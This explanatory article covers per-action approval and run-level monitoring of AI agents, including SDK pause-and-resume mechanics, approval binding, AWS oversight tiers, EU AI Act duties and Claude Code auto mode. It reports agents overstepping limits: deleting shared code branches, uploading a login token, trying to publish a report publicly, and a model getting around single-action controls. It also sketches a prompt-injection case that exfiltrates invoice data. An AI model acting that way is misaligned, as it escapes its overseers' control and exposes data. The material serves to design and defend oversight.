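# Approving an AI agent's actions one by one, and supervising where its run is heading

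## What an agent run is and what a person can approve

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works on a task by using tools. It can search a database, write a file, run a command or send an email, and the model chooses the order of these steps as it goes. Some steps are hard to undo, so developers commonly have the agent pause and ask a person's permission before a sensitive one. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe this pause as the most common and simplest safeguard. Researchers and developers disagree about whether deciding on steps one at a time gives the person control over the work as a whole.

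### The loop

When an engineer says "agent", the developer Simon Willison takes it to mean a language model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent similarly, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents.

By itself, a language model only produces text. To act, it produces a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies details such as the file, recipient or contents. Ordinary software reads the request, carries it out, and adds the result to the text the model receives next. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer with no request in it. OpenAI's developer guide *Running agents* and Anthropic's developer documentation both describe this cycle.

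Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, use the example of an agent that draws on a company's customer and financial records to prepare a report and then emails it outside the company. In a smaller version, a manager types: "Report on the customers who left us last quarter, and email it to Dana at the consultants." The work might go like this:

1. The model requests a search of the customer database for accounts that closed in the quarter. The software runs the search and returns 200 records, with names, phone numbers and reasons for leaving.
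2. The model requests a new file, report.pdf, and supplies its contents. The software writes the file and confirms.
3. The model requests an email to Dana with report.pdf attached. The software sends it and confirms.
4. The model writes that the report is on its way and requests nothing more, so the loop ends.

Any approval of a single action has to happen between the request and its execution. A refusal does not necessarily end the work. In Anthropic's software, the model receives a rejection message instead of the result, and it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

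### Action, run and trajectory

An *action* is one thing an agent does through a tool, such as the database search or the email. Developers also call it a step or a tool call. A *run* is everything an agent does on one task, from the instruction to the final answer, including work it hands to other agents. A *trajectory* is the ordered record of the instructions, actions and their results in a run so far.

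*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) gives the trajectory a formal definition. After t steps it is

τₜ = ((a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ)),

where aᵢ is the action at step i and oᵢ is the observation, meaning whatever the tool returned. The agent draws its next action from a probability distribution π that depends on the task x and on the trajectory:

aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | x, τₜ).

The next action is drawn at random, so the same instruction can lead to different runs. Before a run happens, a person can inspect only a plan for it. The draw also depends on τₜ, so early results shape later actions. In the office task, the search returned phone numbers that nobody had asked for, and from then on the model could put them into the report. Kaptein and colleagues base much of their argument on these two properties.

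Vendors use "run" more narrowly. In OpenAI's guide, a run is one turn of an application, which continues until the agent reaches a stopping point. In Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a run is one stretch of work by an agent that otherwise sleeps, and the transcript of messages and tool calls is a "session". In Anthropic's sense, an agent that orders goods, sleeps until they arrive and then checks them has completed two runs on one task. The wider sense is more useful when discussing approval because an unwanted outcome can develop over several of these shorter runs.

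Late in a long run, the trajectory also contains more than the text the model is working from, because a model can take in only so much text at once. When a conversation nears that limit, Anthropic's software replaces older messages with a summary, and according to its documentation, specific instructions from early on may be lost. Reviewing the full trajectory therefore requires a record that the software keeps separately.

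### Four points at which a person can decide

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that combines four occasions for human judgment in one interface. The office task includes all four.

The manager can judge the plan. Before acting, the agent lists the steps it intends to take, and the manager edits the list. In Magentic-UI, the plan is a sequence of plain-language instructions, and work begins only once the user accepts it. The plan for the office task would have three lines, and the manager could add "totals only, no names" to the second.

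The manager can also judge a single action. The software holds the email and prompts the manager to allow or refuse it. This is *per-action approval*, a rule that an action waits until a person or a model has permitted it. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier evaluates each action before it executes, instead of a person. The manager may also have decided in advance, by giving a *standing approval* that allows every later use of the email tool.

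The manager can step in during the run without waiting for the agent to ask for approval. Magentic-UI shows each action as it happens and lets the user pause the work, take over the browser, change something and hand control back. A manager who saw the phone numbers go into the draft could stop the agent there. This works only if somebody is watching at the right moment or a system raises an alert.

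Last, the manager can judge the result by reading the report and tracing the steps behind it. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), agents at the time typically worked from start to finish, and users inspected only the output. Checking at the end may be enough for a file that is still on the manager's own computer, but by then the email has been sent, and the manager can only ask Dana to delete it.

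### What the reviewer sees

A rule that the email must wait for approval leaves open what the manager sees on the screen when deciding, and there are three main possibilities.

| What the manager sees | What it contains in the office task |
|---|---|
| The action alone | Send report.pdf to Dana |
| The action with its history | The same request, together with the original instruction, the search, the fields it returned and the writing of the file |
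| The whole run | All of that, plus anything other agents did on the same task; no particular action need be waiting |

Suppose the last page of report.pdf lists the departed customers with their phone numbers. The action alone looks fine because the manager asked for an email, Dana is the right recipient and the file name is ordinary. Hossain and colleagues call a violation *local* if it is evident from the proposed action and its details, as when the recipient is someone the user has ruled out. They call it *cumulative* if a reviewer can recognize it only by relating the action to earlier events, such as where the contents of a file came from. The manager could open the attachment, which is sensible for a short report but helps less when the attachment is a spreadsheet of ten thousand rows, or when the figures look harmless and the problem is where they came from.

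Approval screens differ even within these categories. Hossain and colleagues compared four in an experiment on approval decisions. One showed only a short description of the pending action, and another showed only its exact details. The other two also showed the user's original instruction and a full record of earlier events. One of them listed the events in time order, and the other organized the same facts around what the pending action would cause.

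A person reviewing a whole run judges what the work is adding up to, and can do so at any time. A person reviewing one action along with its history is still deciding whether that action, such as sending an email, may go ahead, and uses the history as evidence. The reviewer of the whole run may also have more to look at, such as the steps taken by other agents that handled parts of the task. In Anthropic's software, such an agent returns only its final response to the agent that delegated the work, so the main agent's history contains a summary of that work but not the steps.

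Kaptein and colleagues give a case where this gap would matter. A financial firm separates its advisory and trading sides with an information barrier, and each side has an agent. The advisory agent opens data on a pending deal, then hands a task to the trading agent, whose reply may contain related information. Neither agent has broken a rule by itself. A reviewer who reads only one agent's record could easily miss what happened.

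Much of the disagreement about approving actions depends on which of these displays a writer has in mind. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) criticize guards that inspect each tool call in isolation. Kaptein and colleagues want rules that are also applied to one proposed action at a time, but that take the path so far as an input. So a person could accept much of the criticism of isolated checks and still want someone to approve every consequential action, provided the approver sees the history. Kaptein and colleagues agree that a person with the accumulated context can exercise judgment that no coded rule replicates, but they doubt that a reviewer facing "a wall of context under time pressure" will always do so.

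### The question

If every action in a run had permission, did the outcome have permission as well?

Here, an action "had permission" if a person approved it, a standing approval covered it, an automated reviewer approved it, or a rule in the software allowed it. The outcome is the situation the run leaves behind. In the office task, the outcome is that the consultants now have customers' phone numbers.

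Pandey and colleagues observe that common practice assumes the answer is yes, since it treats a run as approved if each of its steps was approved. They distinguish *local authorization*, a test of whether one action may proceed given the current state, from the *global policy* Φ, which expresses what the user authorized for the episode as a whole. In these terms, the question is whether a run that passes the local test at every step must also satisfy Φ. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) draws a similar contrast between asking whether an action is allowed and asking what outcome a sequence of actions is working toward.

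An outcome can lack permission because the user would have refused it, or because nobody considered it. These two cases are easy to confuse but need different remedies.

The central example in Hossain and colleagues is an outcome that the user has refused in advance. A user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and to send the auditor summary totals only. One of the documents the agent reads contains planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection, which lead it to copy raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. The agent then asks to email the file to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, but the email would disclose the raw rows, which the user ruled out. An outcome can also belong in this category without a stated restriction, if the user would plainly have said no when asked.

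The manager in the office task may instead never have considered that the consultants might see customers' names. If asked, the manager might allow it, forbid it, or ask a lawyer. The email would not contradict any refusal, but the manager would not have decided to share the names either. By approving the email, the manager agreed that Dana should get the report, but it is at least doubtful that this settled anything about the names.

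The difference limits what an automatic check can do. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built predicts the combined effect of a pending action and its history, compares this with the user's stated policy, and returns one of three verdicts, which are allowed, violation or unknown. "Unknown" means that the record of what the agent did is incomplete, not that the user is undecided. The monitor would therefore allow an outcome nobody had considered, unless it fell outside the resources, recipients or uses of data that the policy lists. A check is useful for such outcomes when it refers them to a person while there is still time to decide.

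This became pressing as runs grew from minutes to days. Someone who approves five steps in five minutes still remembers the first at the fifth. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes a stock-ordering agent that waits two days for a manager to approve a price and three weeks for the goods to arrive. Whoever approves a late step in such a run may have forgotten the early steps or never have seen them.

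Three views of what to supervise have formed in response. The first is that a person or an automated reviewer should decide on each consequential action just before it happens. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found frequent prompts for such decisions in four of the five commercial agents they examined. The second is that a person should approve a plan and its limits before any work begins, as users can in Claude Code's Plan Mode. Anthropic introduced this mode to shift oversight from individual steps to the overall strategy. The third is that a person or a monitoring system should follow the whole run as it proceeds and be able to halt it. OpenAI built a monitor of this sort after a long-running model got around controls on single actions.

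## How a run is paused, saved and resumed

In the office task, the agent might ask to send its email on a Friday evening, after the manager has gone home. A program could hold the run in memory until Monday, but a restart over the weekend would erase it. Developers therefore use software that stops the run, saves it to storage and resumes it when an answer arrives, perhaps on another machine. The design of that software determines which question the manager is asked, how much a "yes" covers, and whether the action the agent takes is still the one the manager approved.

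### One pause, step by step

The OpenAI Agents SDK is a kit of ready-made code for building agents. A developer who uses it can attach an approval rule to a sensitive tool. The rule is either "always ask" or a short function that decides from the details of the request. One example in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* is an email tool that needs approval only when the subject line contains the word "spam". If the developer sets the office agent's email tool to always ask, the pause goes like this:

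1. The model requests an email to Dana with report.pdf attached. Before executing the request, the SDK evaluates the tool's approval rule.
2. The rule requires approval, and the SDK finds no decision on file for this request. It records the request as pending and does not send the email.
3. The run pauses at the end of the turn. A turn here is one pass around the loop, meaning a call to the model plus the actions it requested. The SDK returns every pending request along with the *run state*, the saved data from which the run can continue.
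4. The application puts each request to the manager and marks it in the run state as approved or rejected.
5. The application hands the updated state back to the SDK, which continues from the point where it stopped.

This kind of pause is called an *interruption*. It comes at the end of the turn, so actions from the same turn that needed no approval can run first. The run has no final answer yet, and the field for one may be empty, according to OpenAI's *Results and state*. OpenAI tells developers to treat the approval decision as a continuation of the paused run, not as a new message from the user.

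The decision may also come from code. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a pause in which "a person or policy" approves or rejects the action. For some tools, such as those that run commands or edit files, a developer can supply a function that approves or rejects the action immediately, so the run doesn't pause.

If the manager rejects the email, the model receives a rejection message. The developer can set one text for all rejections or write one for a particular request. A sample message in OpenAI's Python guide includes the instruction to "ask for confirmation or propose a safer alternative". The wording can steer what the model tries next. "Take out the phone numbers and ask again" specifies what to fix, but after a bare "rejected", the model might put the same file in a shared folder, using a tool that has no approval rule.

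The manager can decide on some requests and leave others for later. Suppose the agent has asked to email Dana and to delete the temporary files, and the manager approves the email but wants to think about the deletion. When the application resumes the run, the email goes out, the deletion stays pending, and the run pauses again. This is convenient when the requests are independent. When two actions make sense only together, such as refunding a customer and cancelling the order, approving only one can leave the work half done.

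### One list for the whole run

Agents often pass work to other agents. In a *handoff*, a second agent takes over the conversation. An agent can also call a second agent as a tool and wait for its answer, in which case the second agent is *nested* inside the first agent's run. An approval system that covered only the first agent would miss whatever the others did.

OpenAI calls its approval system "run-wide" because it covers every agent in a run. If the office agent hands the mailing to a separate mail agent, and that agent asks to send the report, the request appears in the list that the outer run returns. Once the manager has decided, the application resumes the original agent, which lets the mail agent continue. A nested agent like the mail agent can require two kinds of approval, one to start it and one for each sensitive tool it later uses, so permission to start the mail agent does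 not include permission to send a particular email.

For this to work across a long wait, the saved file has to include the paused inner run as well as the outer one. This was not always reliable, and OpenAI's release notes for version 0.9.1 of the Python edition list a fix that preserves the approval state of nested agents through saving and loading.

"Run-wide" covers only the agents that one SDK run starts or hands over to. In the information-barrier example from Kaptein and colleagues, the trading agent's requests would appear in the same list as the advisory agent's only if the firm had built both agents into one run. A firm that wants to keep the two sides apart would probably not build them that way.

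### How a standing approval works

By default, an approval covers a single request, which the SDK identifies by a unique number. The application can also offer "always approve" or "always reject", which allows or forbids the tool for the rest of the run. OpenAI's *RunState* documents how the saved data records approvals, with a list for individually approved requests and a single true-or-false value for a standing approval.

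A standing approval is stored as a single "true", so it can't include conditions. A manager who chooses "always approve" when asked about the email to Dana also approves emails to anyone else, with any attachment. The choice also overrides the developer's approval rule, because the SDK pauses only if it finds no stored decision. For example, the Python edition of *Human-in-the-loop* has a sample email tool that requires approval when the subject line mentions a refund. If a manager gives a standing approval at the first refund email, later ones are sent without a prompt.

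Standing approvals are saved as part of the run state. A colleague who resumes the run three weeks later therefore inherits every "always" approval the first manager granted, and will see no prompts for those tools. Ideally, the application would list these approvals on screen before resuming the run.

Strands Agents, another framework for building agents, can let a person's answer stay in force for a limited stretch of work, and it handles saving such answers more carefully. When it saves the agent, it leaves out those that are no longer active, because saving them "would give a restored agent a standing approval". Preventing these accidental permissions is compatible in principle with the design of OpenAI's SDK, which preserves a permission that somebody deliberately extended.

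### What the saved file contains

To store a paused run, the software converts it into text, a step called *serialization*. The text can go into a file or a database, and the server need not stay on in the meantime. In OpenAI's SDK it contains:

- the user's original instruction, and the messages, tool requests and tool results since then;
- the approvals and rejections so far, with any rejection messages;
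- the agent now in charge, the current turn number and the maximum;
- usage, meaning how many requests the run has made to the model and how much text they involved;
- paused runs of nested agents;
- the application's own context, which is whatever data the developer has attached to the run, such as a customer number.

If the developer's context includes a password or an access key, this file will contain it too, and OpenAI advises against keeping secrets in the context unless they are meant to be saved with the run. By default, the SDK does leave out the key for its own logging service. An older edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* for Python recommended keeping sensitive data out of the saved file by replacing the context when loading a run. The newer edition corrects this, since replacing the context on loading doesn't change a file that already exists.

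Saving tool results can also expose sensitive data. The run state includes the 200 customer records that the office agent's search returned, so while the request waits for the manager, an extra copy of those customers' phone numbers is stored in whatever database holds pending approvals.

The surrounding software can also change during a long wait. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* describes its kit as "still evolving rapidly". Version 0.8.0 of the Python edition changed the default handling of some tool failures, so that the model could receive an error message where previously the whole run would have failed. Version 0.16.0, according to OpenAI, changed the default model from gpt-4.1 to gpt-5.4-mini. If a developer who had not named a model made that upgrade during the wait, the manager's approval would release an email written by the old model, and the new model would do the rest of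 the work.

OpenAI recommends storing a version number with each paused run, keeping the old and new versions of the software installed side by side, and resuming each run on the version it started on. This keeps the run's behavior consistent, but an old run also finishes with any faults in the old code that the developer has since fixed.

### Whether limits survive the pause

Developers often cap a run as a whole. The SDK stops a run after ten turns by default. If every approval reset the count, an agent that asked for permission often enough would never reach the cap.

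OpenAI's design keeps the turn count when a run is paused. The saved run state includes the current turn, the maximum, and a marker for whether the current turn has already been counted, so a run that pauses in its fourth turn of ten has six left when it resumes. OpenAI gives consistent turn counts as one reason to treat an approval as a paused run. The limit holds only if the resuming code starts from the saved count, and frameworks have not always done this correctly. A list of changes to Strands Agents includes a fix to preserve "cumulative accounting" across saving and loading.

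Even when turns are counted correctly, the limit restricts an agent less than it appears to. One turn can contain several actions, so an agent may send thirty emails in ten turns. If an application starts a new SDK run for each user message, the agent gets ten new turns each time, even if all the messages belong to one task. Developers can also switch the limit off in version 0.16.0 and later of the Python edition.

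A developer can supply a new context object when loading a saved run, and by default the SDK merges the saved approvals into it. OpenAI's description of the merge does not mention the usage totals. A developer who uses those totals to enforce a token budget, which caps how much text the model may process, should test whether they carry over.

The SDK can automatically check the user's first message, for example to block forbidden requests, but OpenAI notes that resuming from a saved state does not trigger these checks again. If company policy changed during a three-week wait, the resumed run would not check the original instruction against the new policy.

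### Restarting from a checkpoint

In LangGraph, a library from LangChain, a developer writes the agent as a graph of *nodes*, each a piece of ordinary code. LangGraph saves the graph's state at intervals as *checkpoints* and uses a *thread identifier* to select which one to load. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, the developer can call for a pause anywhere inside a node and attach any question or data to it, and the pause can last indefinitely.

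The reviewer's reply can be more than yes or no. In one of LangChain's samples, the reviewer can change an email's recipient, subject or text while approving it. A manager could use a similar form to delete the phone numbers and approve the rest.

Resuming is the difficult part, because LangGraph reruns the interrupted node from its beginning rather than from the line where the code paused. Any code in the node before the question therefore runs twice. When the code reaches the question again, LangGraph supplies the saved answer and continues.

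An agent that orders stock might have one node that pays the supplier a $4,000 deposit, requests the manager's approval for the order, and then places it. On Monday the node pays the deposit and pauses. Because the node has not finished, the checkpoint has no record of the payment. When the manager approves the order on Wednesday, the node restarts from the beginning, pays another $4,000, receives the saved approval and places the order.

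The same thing happens if the manager says no, because the node has to restart to receive the answer. A node that pays first and then asks *k* questions one after another starts *k* + 1 times and makes *k* + 1 payments.

There are two main repairs. The developer can make the payment safe to repeat, a property called *idempotency*. One way is to send the bank or payment service a fixed reference, such as "deposit for order 1187". If the service supports such references, it recognizes the second request as a repeat and does not charge again. The reference must be the same each time, so the node cannot generate it at random or from the clock. The other repair is to move the payment after the question. They have different effects when the manager refuses:

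| Order of steps in the node | Paid if the manager says yes | Paid if the manager says no |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, ask, place the order | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Pay with a fixed reference, ask, place the order | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Ask, pay, place the order | $4,000 | $0 |

The fixed reference prevents the double payment, but the company still pays a deposit on an order the manager turned down. Moving the payment is the better repair if the manager's approval was supposed to cover the deposit.

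If a step has to come before the question, such as preparing the material the reviewer will read, the developer can put it in a separate node, which finishes before the pause and does not run again. LangChain's *Durable execution* also describes *tasks*, units of work whose results LangGraph stores and reuses when the run resumes. With either arrangement, if the machine fails after a payment but before LangGraph has saved the result, the software will run the step again, so a payment should still carry a fixed reference.

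In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a developer named Anthony reported duplicate log entries after every resume and asked whether a node could detect that it was being resumed. Another participant answered that there was no supported way to do this and that the repetition was "the contract". Anthony's team decided to split its nodes.

OpenAI's SDK largely avoids the problem because it applies its approval rule before any of the tool's code runs. LangGraph lets developers pause in the middle of their own code, so they must make sure that the code before the pause can safely run again.

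Rerunning a node can also attach an answer to the wrong question. When a node asks several questions, LangGraph matches saved answers to them by position. Suppose a node goes down a list of unpaid invoices and asks a manager to approve each one. It asks about invoice A and pauses. Before the manager says yes, a new invoice, Z, is added to the top of the list. The node then restarts, asks about Z first, and receives the "yes" meant for A, so Z is approved without the manager having seen it. LangChain warns developers against looping over lists that may change between executions.

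### When the world changes during the wait

An approval can become outdated even when the software resumes the run correctly. The manager approves the email to Dana on Monday morning, but another process rewrote report.pdf on Sunday. The approval still matches the saved request, which has the same recipient and file name, but the file's contents have changed. In the stock-ordering case, the supplier may have raised the price by the time the order goes in.

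UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, lists as a common misunderstanding the claim that "An approval, once given, stays valid until it is used." Its remedy is for the agent to prepare an exact description of the effect before anyone approves it. In its example, an agent is preparing to publish a make-up quiz. The description names the course, quiz and student, the opening and closing times, and a *digest* of the questions. A digest is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the code.

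The approval then refers to the digest *h* of the whole description. It also includes an expiry time, 15 minutes after the decision in the slides, and a number that the system will accept only once. The software carries out the action only if

time now < expiry time,
*h*(current description) = *h*(approved description), and
the one-time number is unused.

These tests ensure that the action is the approved one and that nobody can use the approval twice. Circumstances may have changed since the approval, so the software also rechecks a list of *preconditions* immediately before acting. For the quiz, these include that the student has not attempted it and that nobody has published it. If any of these no longer holds, the software stops and prepares a new request for approval. After acting, it writes a *receipt* of what changed, which someone can check against the outside system without relying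 on the agent's account.

The 15 minutes start when the manager decides, so a request can still wait all weekend for an answer. Conditions can change during that wait, which is why the check at the moment of action compares current conditions with those when the agent prepared the request, not just with those when the manager clicked "approve".

An approval has to be bound to everything that matters about the action's effect, and it is easy to leave something out. In June 2026 the developer peibekwe proposed a change to a Microsoft code repository, *Python: Additional bug fix for declarative workflows*, that locked an approved tool call's inputs to the ones in the request. An automated review found that the result's destination still depended on data that could change after approval, so the output could go to a different conversation from the one in effect when the person approved the call.

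Preconditions have a similar weakness, since the software rechecks only what someone thought to list. A reviewer may also never answer. For sensitive security work, OpenAI advises that the system refuse the action if the review times out, and the UT Austin slides also reject treating a reviewer's absence as consent.

Binding ties an approval to an exact action, but it does not ensure that the approver understands what they are approving. A digest of report.pdf would guarantee that Dana receives exactly the file the manager approved, but the file would still include the phone numbers on its last page, even if the manager had not noticed them.

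### One question per action

OpenAI's sample program for approvals prints one line for each pending request, with the agent's name, the tool's name, the arguments and the question "Do you approve?" In the office task, the manager would see the action without its history.

Just before printing that line, the same program saves the run state to a file. For the office task, that file would contain the manager's instruction, the search, the 200 records and the request that wrote the report. The evidence that something is wrong would be in the file, but the sample does not show it to the reviewer. A developer can build a fuller screen from the same data. For security work, OpenAI advises giving a reviewer the exact action "and only the context needed to evaluate it". That is a sensible way to keep a prompt readable, but the developer has to choose the context before knowing what will go wrong.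 Someone designing an email prompt might well include the recipient and the attachment but leave out the database search from two steps earlier.

Even with more information on the screen, the reviewer would still decide on one action at a time. The run-wide list gathers requests from every agent in the run, and the SDK's approve and reject functions each take one item from it. A reviewer can reject two requests that are harmless separately and harmful together, but only by noticing the combination, since the software doesn't present them as a single decision. The reviewer also has no way to approve an email and object to where the work is going. The application can stop the run by never resuming it, but the developer has to add that option to the screen.

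The mechanism for pausing a run also allows broader questions. AG-UI's *Interrupt-Aware Run Lifecycle Proposal*, a proposed standard for communication between agents and the screens people use, would let an interruption include a reason and any data the developer wants to show. In one example, an agent asks to delete old user accounts, and the request includes the number of affected rows, 42, and a plan for restoring them. The user approves but asks for batches of ten and a trial run. The proposal lists a "policy hold" as well as human approval among the possible reasons for a pause, so a *trajectory monitor* could start one even when no sensitive tool is involved. Such a monitor reads the run as it grows and can stop it, as OpenAI's monitor for long-running models does.

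LangGraph already has most of what this would take. Its "graceful shutdown" lets an outside program ask a run to finish its current step, save a checkpoint and halt. The application can later resume the run with the same thread identifier. LangChain intends this for cases such as a server restart, but a monitor could send the same signal when the office agent copied phone numbers into the report. A person could then read the record and decide whether the work should continue, even though no particular action was waiting for approval. Because the run finishes its current step before halting, an email being sent in that step would still go out.

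In OpenAI's SDK, a developer could get a similar effect through the approval rules. In the Python edition, a rule written as a function receives the run's context along with the details of the request. A monitor could set a warning flag in that context, and every tool's rule could require approval while the flag was set. But a standing approval would defeat this, because the SDK would apply it and continue without pausing. If the manager had chosen "always approve" for email, the report would still go to Dana even after the monitor set the flag. The developer would have to clear the standing approvals when the flag was set, or have the monitor cancel the run. An application that receives output as it is produced can cancel a turn midway and resume it later from the saved state.

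## The case for checking each consequential action

The software that pauses a run requests approval for one action at a time, partly because this is convenient for programmers. But there is also a serious argument that the single action is the right thing to control.

An agent can affect a file, a bank account or a customer only when ordinary software carries out the model's request, so a check at that point works whatever has gone wrong earlier. If the email tool cannot run without a recorded "yes", an agent cannot send an unapproved email, whether it has misunderstood the task or is following instructions planted in a document. Other kinds of oversight also depend on this check. A plan is a prediction of what the agent will do, and only a check on its actions can hold it to the plan. A monitor that detects trouble in a run can stop it only by blocking the next action.

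Few of an agent's actions are irreversible, so a person has to decide on only a small share of them. Each decision also leaves a record of who allowed what, when, and on what information. If a customer complains that the agent emailed her phone number to consultants, the company can look up who approved the email and what that person saw on the screen. It is much harder to say who is responsible when a run gradually changes direction over three days.

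An agent affects the world mostly through its actions, though a person may also act on a wrong final answer. Reading can also do harm, because a web request can leak a password in the requested address. The check has to cover every route to the same effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An approval rule for only the internal upload would not have covered the second attempt.

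### Which actions should wait

If every action had to wait for approval, the people approving them would soon stop reading them. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business for companies that build agents, warns that sending everything to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals". A companion guide, AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts actions into three tiers by their impact and whether they can be undone. "Autonomous" actions are low-risk and reversible, and run without involving anyone. "Notify" actions are medium-risk and also run, but the system tells an operator. "Approve" actions are high-risk or irreversible, and wait for a person.

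Impact is largely a question of reach, meaning how many people and systems an action touches. An action can score high on one measure and low on the other. Deleting a scratch file is irreversible and hardly matters. A wrong price on ten thousand product pages is easy to correct, but customers may have placed orders before anyone corrects it. Applied to the office task, with one extra step added, the tiers might look like this:

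| Action | Can someone undo it? | Whom does it reach? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the customer database | It changes nothing | Nobody | Autonomous |
| Write report.pdf | Yes, by deleting the file | The manager | Autonomous |
| Put the draft in the team's shared folder | Mostly, if nobody has copied it | Colleagues | Notify |
| Email report.pdf to Dana | No | An outside company and the customers in the report | Approve |

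An action's tier can also depend on circumstances. AWS recommends combining fixed facts, such as the kind of action and the resource it affects, with signals like the time of day, recent anomalies and how often similar requests have come in. A single deletion might then go ahead without approval, while the fiftieth in an hour would have to wait for it. A rule that counts recent requests already uses a little of the run's history.

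AWS wants ordinary code to make the final decision on which tier applies. If a language model assigned the tier after reading the same untrusted material as the agent, text planted in that material could cause the model to mark a dangerous request as low-risk. The code runs outside the agent, at a gateway that every request must pass through, so the agent cannot bypass it.

In its guidance, AWS asks that each approval request include the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history of the run, and it lists showing a reviewer "the proposed action only" among the common mistakes. If nobody answers in time, the system should send the request to a second reviewer or, typically, block the action. The log should record the reviewer, the reason and the time.

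One of the two guides lets medium-risk actions run with a notice, while the other requires one reviewer's approval even for low-risk changes. Under the second rule, the manager would also have to approve the creation of report.pdf, which would bring back some of the routine prompts that tiers are meant to remove.

AWS accepts standing approvals for routine operations, but only if each one covers a specific command, resource or form of request, and someone can later audit and revoke it. Riskier operations should need fresh confirmation at set intervals or be ineligible for standing approval. AWS says companies should never approve all future operations of a type without limiting their details. The "always approve" option in OpenAI's kit gives this kind of unlimited approval, since it lets a tool run with any recipient and any attachment.

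### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as remote biometric identification or screening job applicants, and AI built into certain regulated products. The office agent would probably not count. The consolidated text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, says that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and its context. As appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

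- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behavior;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

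None of this requires a person to approve each action in advance. Overriding a particular output is fairly close to deciding on a single action, while the stop button better suits someone following a whole run. The Article does contain one strict approval rule, which applies when a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data. The organization using the system may not act on the identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in some law enforcement, migration, border and asylum uses. The lawmakers wrote an explicit approval requirement for only this kind of decision, which counts against reading a general one into the rest of the Article.

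These duties do not apply yet. They start on December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the dates. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerns quality management.

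Sirkkavaara (2026), in *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, argues that the Article requires oversight of an agent to leave evidence for each action. This is one contributor's reading, not an official interpretation, and Sirkkavaara also offers a software tool, Vaara, for producing such evidence. According to Sirkkavaara, companies treat oversight as something they settle before deployment, by testing the model and installing a dashboard. But an agent that passed every test can still do damage through the actions it chooses, so a duty to oversee it "in use" has force only if it applies to each action. Sirkkavaara therefore proposes that, for every consequential action, a tamper-evident log should record the decision to permit it, refuse it or send it to a person, and the reason. Any risk score should come with a margin of uncertainty, because a score of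 0.4 that could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85 calls for more caution than one that could be from 0.35 to 0.45.

Remy Wehrung, replying on the same site, objected that the first question is why anyone gave an agent permission to read, export and delete data together. Wehrung also pointed out that regulators do not supervise banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Sirkkavaara answered that banks do score every transaction and pass a small fraction to people for review. Sirkkavaara added that without a record of what the agent did, outsiders have only the company's word that the permissions were sensible.

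Sirkkavaara argues persuasively that a company needs a detailed record of what an agent did to show that it oversaw the agent effectively. But the legal text requires somewhat less. The Act's record-keeping rule, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces in full, requires logs of events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, and doesn't mention a decision on every action. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organizations that use high-risk systems must keep those logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The record should also connect actions to one another. In Sirkkavaara's own example, an agent reads, exports and then deletes data, and each action could look acceptable alone.

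### Putting a model in the approver's place

A person can be slow, absent or tired of clicking, so another version of per-action approval has a model decide on each action instead. Anthropic released one such system, Claude Code's auto mode, on March 24, 2026, as Willison noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It was meant for developers who would otherwise switch off all permission prompts, but Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended using it only in isolated environments.

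Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents that prompted the design. One agent deleted shared branches of a code project after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these to overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. It also considers honest mistakes, planted instructions and a model with aims of its own, and in every case the defense is to block the action.

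The March design sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run immediately. So do actions covered by a user's own narrow rules. When auto mode starts, the software sets aside rules known to be too broad, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the agent do almost anything without review.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review. Programmers normally keep such files under version control, which records each change so that they can inspect or reverse it.
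3. The rest goes to the automated reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, outside services, files elsewhere on the machine and the starting of other agents.

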